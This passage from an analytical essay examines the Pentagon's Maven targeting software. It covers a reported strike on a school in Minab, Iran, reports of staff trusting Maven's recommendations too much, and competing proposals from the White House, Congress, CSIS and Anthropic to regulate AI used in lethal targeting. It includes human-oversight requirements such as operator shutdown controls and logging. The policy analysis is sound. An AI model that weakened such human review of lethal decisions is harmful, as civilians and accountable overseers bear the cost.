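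This arithmetic is limited because commanders can prepare fixed targets months before a war, so the review need not happen on the day of the strike. The rates also do not show how often users reject what Maven proposes. A high rejection rate would suggest that people still judge the proposals, but it could also mean that the proposals are poor. A rejection rate near zero would be worrying unless the software were almost always right.

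### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

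The school had once shared a compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. By 2016, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

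The Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that the intelligence was years out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

All of these failures could have happened without AI, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Shanahan, who once ran Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions in *Iran* (2026).

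Bloomberg's later investigation implicates Maven more directly. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the mislabelled site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. This is the most direct evidence so far of automation bias in Maven's use, though it comes from anonymous sources. It is compatible with Semafor's account, since staff who trusted Maven too much could have missed an error caused by an old record.

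Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The newspaper also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-crunching programs were to blame.

The military investigation has not publicly resolved this. Its findings went to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites sources who said that by early July leaders had not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace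 that stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further study. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

The public cannot tell who looked at the school's entry or for how long, or whether the same staff would have caught the error without Maven. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, and critics who think the approval was empty would agree on that point.

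The second argument is the strongest of the three. It shows a serious risk, which Minab suggests is real, but it does not show that officers approve most of Maven's targets without judgement. Minab also suggests that speed is not the only problem, since more time to review the same outdated record would probably not have saved the school, whereas a recent satellite image might have.

### Whether the software could reduce civilian harm

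The same case supports an argument for more software. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that connecting the databases and adding AI would reduce errors. An automated check against a public service such as Google Maps could flag a school for human review. A program can repeat that check for thousands of listed targets on the morning of an attack, which a small staff cannot do. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also describes potential for better awareness and more informed decisions, along with significant risks.

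This is plausible, and the experiments partly support it, because participants often rejected correct advice. When the software is right and the user is wrong, more deference saves lives. But published evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm is much harder to find than evidence that it has sped up targeting.

The benefit also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. In Minab, they bypassed warnings. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions that affected the team's role. A software check helps only if someone has the authority and time to stop a strike because of it.

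### A short step from approval to autonomy

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, published an open letter in 2018 supporting the Google employees who opposed Maven. The group argued that commanders who came to see object recognition as reliable would be tempted to reduce or remove human review, and that armed drones that killed without human supervision would then be only a short step away.

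The argument needs two premises. The technical one is that the software that finds targets for a person could, with little change, find them for a weapon. The other, about motive, is that an approval that takes time and rarely changes the outcome will come to look like a delay.

The technical step is shorter for some targets than for others. Object-detection models on the small computers that drones carry perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, Steckler reports, and unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot. Building a drone that hunts moving vehicles by itself is therefore harder than the letter implied. Automating a strike on a fixed building is much easier, because a cruise missile can already fly itself to a set of coordinates. Connecting the missile to a list of proposed targets would mostly require software and permission.

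The premise about motive has gained support since 2018. Commanders in the war with Iran reportedly bypassed warnings to supply targets faster, but by all published accounts they still required human approval.

Defenders answer that removing the approval would make the software and missile together an autonomous weapon system, which would normally need senior review under the directive. This answers the letter's literal warning well, because a commander could not lawfully remove the approval just by changing a setting. But the directive is a weaker protection than a law, since the Pentagon can rewrite it.

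The answer also applies only when the approval is removed completely. A command could cut the time for each target from ten minutes to ten seconds without triggering a senior review, as long as a person formally chose each one. The letter's warning included this case, since it covered reducing human review as well as removing it.

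## Proposals to regulate targeting software as well as weapons

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and within five days the House and Senate armed services committees had approved their own texts on military AI. Analysts have proposed new definitions, and Anthropic has tried to set limits by contract. Some of these proposals would apply to Maven as the military uses it now, with a person ordering each strike, while others would apply only to a later version that attacks without a person's order.

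### The presidential order

NSPM-11, a national security presidential memorandum on AI, required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards to keep pace with AI. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Its first revision took ten years. The memorandum also calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests that the White House wants looser rules rather than a longer list of systems to review. It leaves the new wording to the Pentagon, so Maven's position under the directive did not change when Trump signed it.

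The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of 5 December 2026, the 2023 text was still the latest publicly known version of the directive. The Pentagon published both that version and the one before it, so the revision is most likely late, although an unpublished one could exist.

The department has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for the start of operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command may therefore be set up before anyone outside the Pentagon knows which rules it will work under.

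In a letter to Hegseth that DefenseScoop obtained in June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations, which the present directive does not cover unless they come from a weapon system. Gallego also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after one bad incident. That possibility would give an adversary a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing one.

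### The House text

The proposal that would most clearly cover Maven is the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence authorization bill, which sets much of the Pentagon's policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The text names operational planning, target development, engagement recommendation and weaponeering (working out which weapon would have the desired effect on a target).

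Maven performs most of the functions the proposed rule covers. Moving a detection into the targeting workflow is part of target development, and ranking strike aircraft is at least close to weaponeering. Because the rule describes software that advises a person, it would apply to Maven even if a person makes the final decision, which is the usual defence. Applying the rule also would not require deciding whether Maven is a weapon system.

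The outer limits of the wording are less clear. A language model that summarises intelligence for a strike planner probably influences the decision "materially", while the routine situation reports that Marines file through a Maven application probably do not, unless a planner relies on them. The guidelines would work better if they applied to each function rather than to the whole platform. The word "intended" could also be a problem, because a supplier could describe a component by its narrow function, as Google did in 2018, when the military has a wider use in mind.

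Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the measure would be a "big change". He said planners used to ask software how to hit a given target, but now they also ask it which targets to attack and with what. Members of a conventional planning staff have many kinds of expertise and check one another. An AI system may take the same factors into account, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, also supports oversight by Congress, but he worries that restrictions will outlast their purpose because officials may be slow to loosen them as the technology improves.

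The House text imposes a much weaker duty. It calls for guidelines, and the Pentagon could arguably comply with a page that repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Guidelines also depend on people following them, and in October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's existing ones (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition.

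### The Senate text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense bill on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the AI language to a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that other parts come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

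The text would turn the directive's standard of human judgement and its review process into law. It then adds detail that the directive lacks:

- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, with a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
- the system must give them adequate monitoring data;
- it must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- the Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

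The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Congress would be giving the office this added work while the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposes cutting its funding by two-thirds. The text also bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not bar AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

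Whether Maven must meet these requirements will depend on which systems the final law covers. The framework addresses military AI as well as autonomous weapons, which favours including Maven. However, some of the duties suit machines that act by themselves. Operators have little need for a shutdown control in the current Maven workflow, because no strike happens until somebody orders one. Similarly, writing the senior review into law would not make it apply to Maven as long as a person selects each target.

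The duty to keep records would matter more. After the Minab strike, a log of the data behind the school's entry could have helped investigators separate an error in the software from an error in the old database. The log might not have shown how long an officer looked at the entry. To find out whether approval has become a formality, investigators would also need records of the time reviewers spent and the proposals they rejected. The term "logic" is also difficult to apply here. A ranking formula can be written down, but if Clark is right about the black box, a log of a language model's inputs and outputs would still leave its reasoning obscure.

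NOTUS objects that the bill requires human judgement without detailing what that would look like. The added controls partly address this objection by specifying what an operator must be able to do, but they set no minimum for what the operator must know or consider before approving a strike.

### The bill's progress

Neither text was close to becoming law by the autumn, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. House leaders also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification measure that had stalled in the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

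In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft in mid-October. The Pentagon seems to be planning in case Congress does not act. According to its 30 November memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if legislation for the new command does not pass.

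If the bill does advance, negotiators will have to reconcile the House and Senate versions. Liang describes the House version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon, but it is the one that expressly names software that only makes recommendations. A law that combined the House's scope with the Senate's record-keeping provisions would affect Maven more than either version alone.

### Redefining the weapon

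Bondar and Mande, at CSIS, would define targeting software as an autonomous weapon system if it selects and engages targets without an operator. They argue that software now connects the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, and that this chain should itself be treated as a weapon system. They want regulation, doctrine, tactics and training to reflect this definition, and they also call for closer work with industry, so their purpose is partly to help the military fight with such software.

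The proposal would close a gap that could let developers present a missile and the program that supplies its coordinates separately, each as exempt from senior review, even if the two together chose and destroyed a building. The 2023 directive arguably covers that combination already, but the new definition would make the software itself subject to review.

The proposal would not cover Maven today, because a person still orders each strike, however quickly. It would cover less of what the military currently does than the House text would, even though calling software a weapon makes it sound more radical.

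Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, would rather update the existing definitions than overhaul them. He complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means while the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons. Greater precision would help most with borderline weapons, such as drone swarms and Anduril's Altius. For Maven, "weapon system" is the term that needs a clearer definition. If a new definition specified how closely software must be connected to a launcher to count as part of the weapon, programme managers would know when an added connection triggers a review. It could also confirm that Maven is outside the directive.

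### Anthropic's line by contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned a similar boundary. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon retaliated in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented against a prominent American technology company.

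Claude was meanwhile in use in Maven. This was consistent with Anthropic's position, because Maven's users order the strikes and the company's safeguard concerned weapons that need no such order. Anthropic set its limit at roughly the point where the directive requires senior review, but the directive allows autonomous weapons after approval, while Anthropic refused to supply them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put troops and civilians at risk, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future. The same concern applies to target nomination, though less strongly, because a reviewer may catch the model's mistake if there is enough time.

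The Pentagon held that the law, rather than a private supplier, should set the limits on military operations. There is a good argument for this, since voters can hold a government to account for its wars but not a software company, and commanders need to know that a tool will remain available during an operation. But "any lawful use" is a broad permission because the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and is not itself a law.

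A contract can regulate targeting software quickly, but it binds only one supplier for as long as the deal lasts, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that sets fewer conditions. This contract also gave no protection to people whom Maven might wrongly propose as targets, because it permitted use for proposing targets.

### Delay, vagueness and lost advantage

The proposals differ most clearly when applied to two versions of Maven.

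| Rule or proposal | Maven with a person ordering each strike | Maven striking without approval | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive of 2023 | Not covered | Covered as part of an autonomous weapon | Senior review, unless exempt or waived |
| NSPM-11 | Depends on the revision | Depends on the revision | Update and yearly review of the directive |
| House text | Covered | Covered | Guidelines |
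| Senate text | Depends on the final scope | Covered | Operator controls, testing, records |
| CSIS | Not covered | Covered, including the software itself | Review as an autonomous weapon |
| Anthropic's terms | Permitted | Refused | No use of Claude |

Delay is a serious objection to requiring senior review of everyday targeting software. Developers can improve such software within days, as they did in an early Maven trial. Three senior officials could not practically approve every change, and requiring them to do so would keep worse software in use longer. The objection is much weaker against requirements for logs, incident reports and testing before release. An automatic log takes no time from the officer deciding on a strike. A minimum review time for each target would slow attacks, but neither committee is known to have proposed one.

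Critics fear that vague terms such as "appropriate" judgement and "ultimate" responsibility will permit almost anything, while officers have mistakenly read a ban into the directive. A statute with similar wording could cause the same confusion and would carry more legal weight. Some flexibility is still necessary, because a missile defence crew and a planner with a month to study a building cannot follow the same procedure. Congress could leave the standard of judgement flexible but specify exactly what evidence the Pentagon must keep.

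The argument that regulation would forfeit a military advantage is strongest for weapons that have to react faster than people can. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the view of some defence leaders that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That is a reason not to ban such weapons, but it is a weak reason to oppose keeping records of how Maven's proposals came about. Gallego's warning about bases also suggests that a badly tested system could itself put the military at a disadvantage. Bender's fear of outdated restrictions is reasonable, but Congress could amend the rules in the defence authorization bill it writes every year. The yearly review under NSPM-11 would also let the Pentagon update the rules, including by relaxing protections without a vote.
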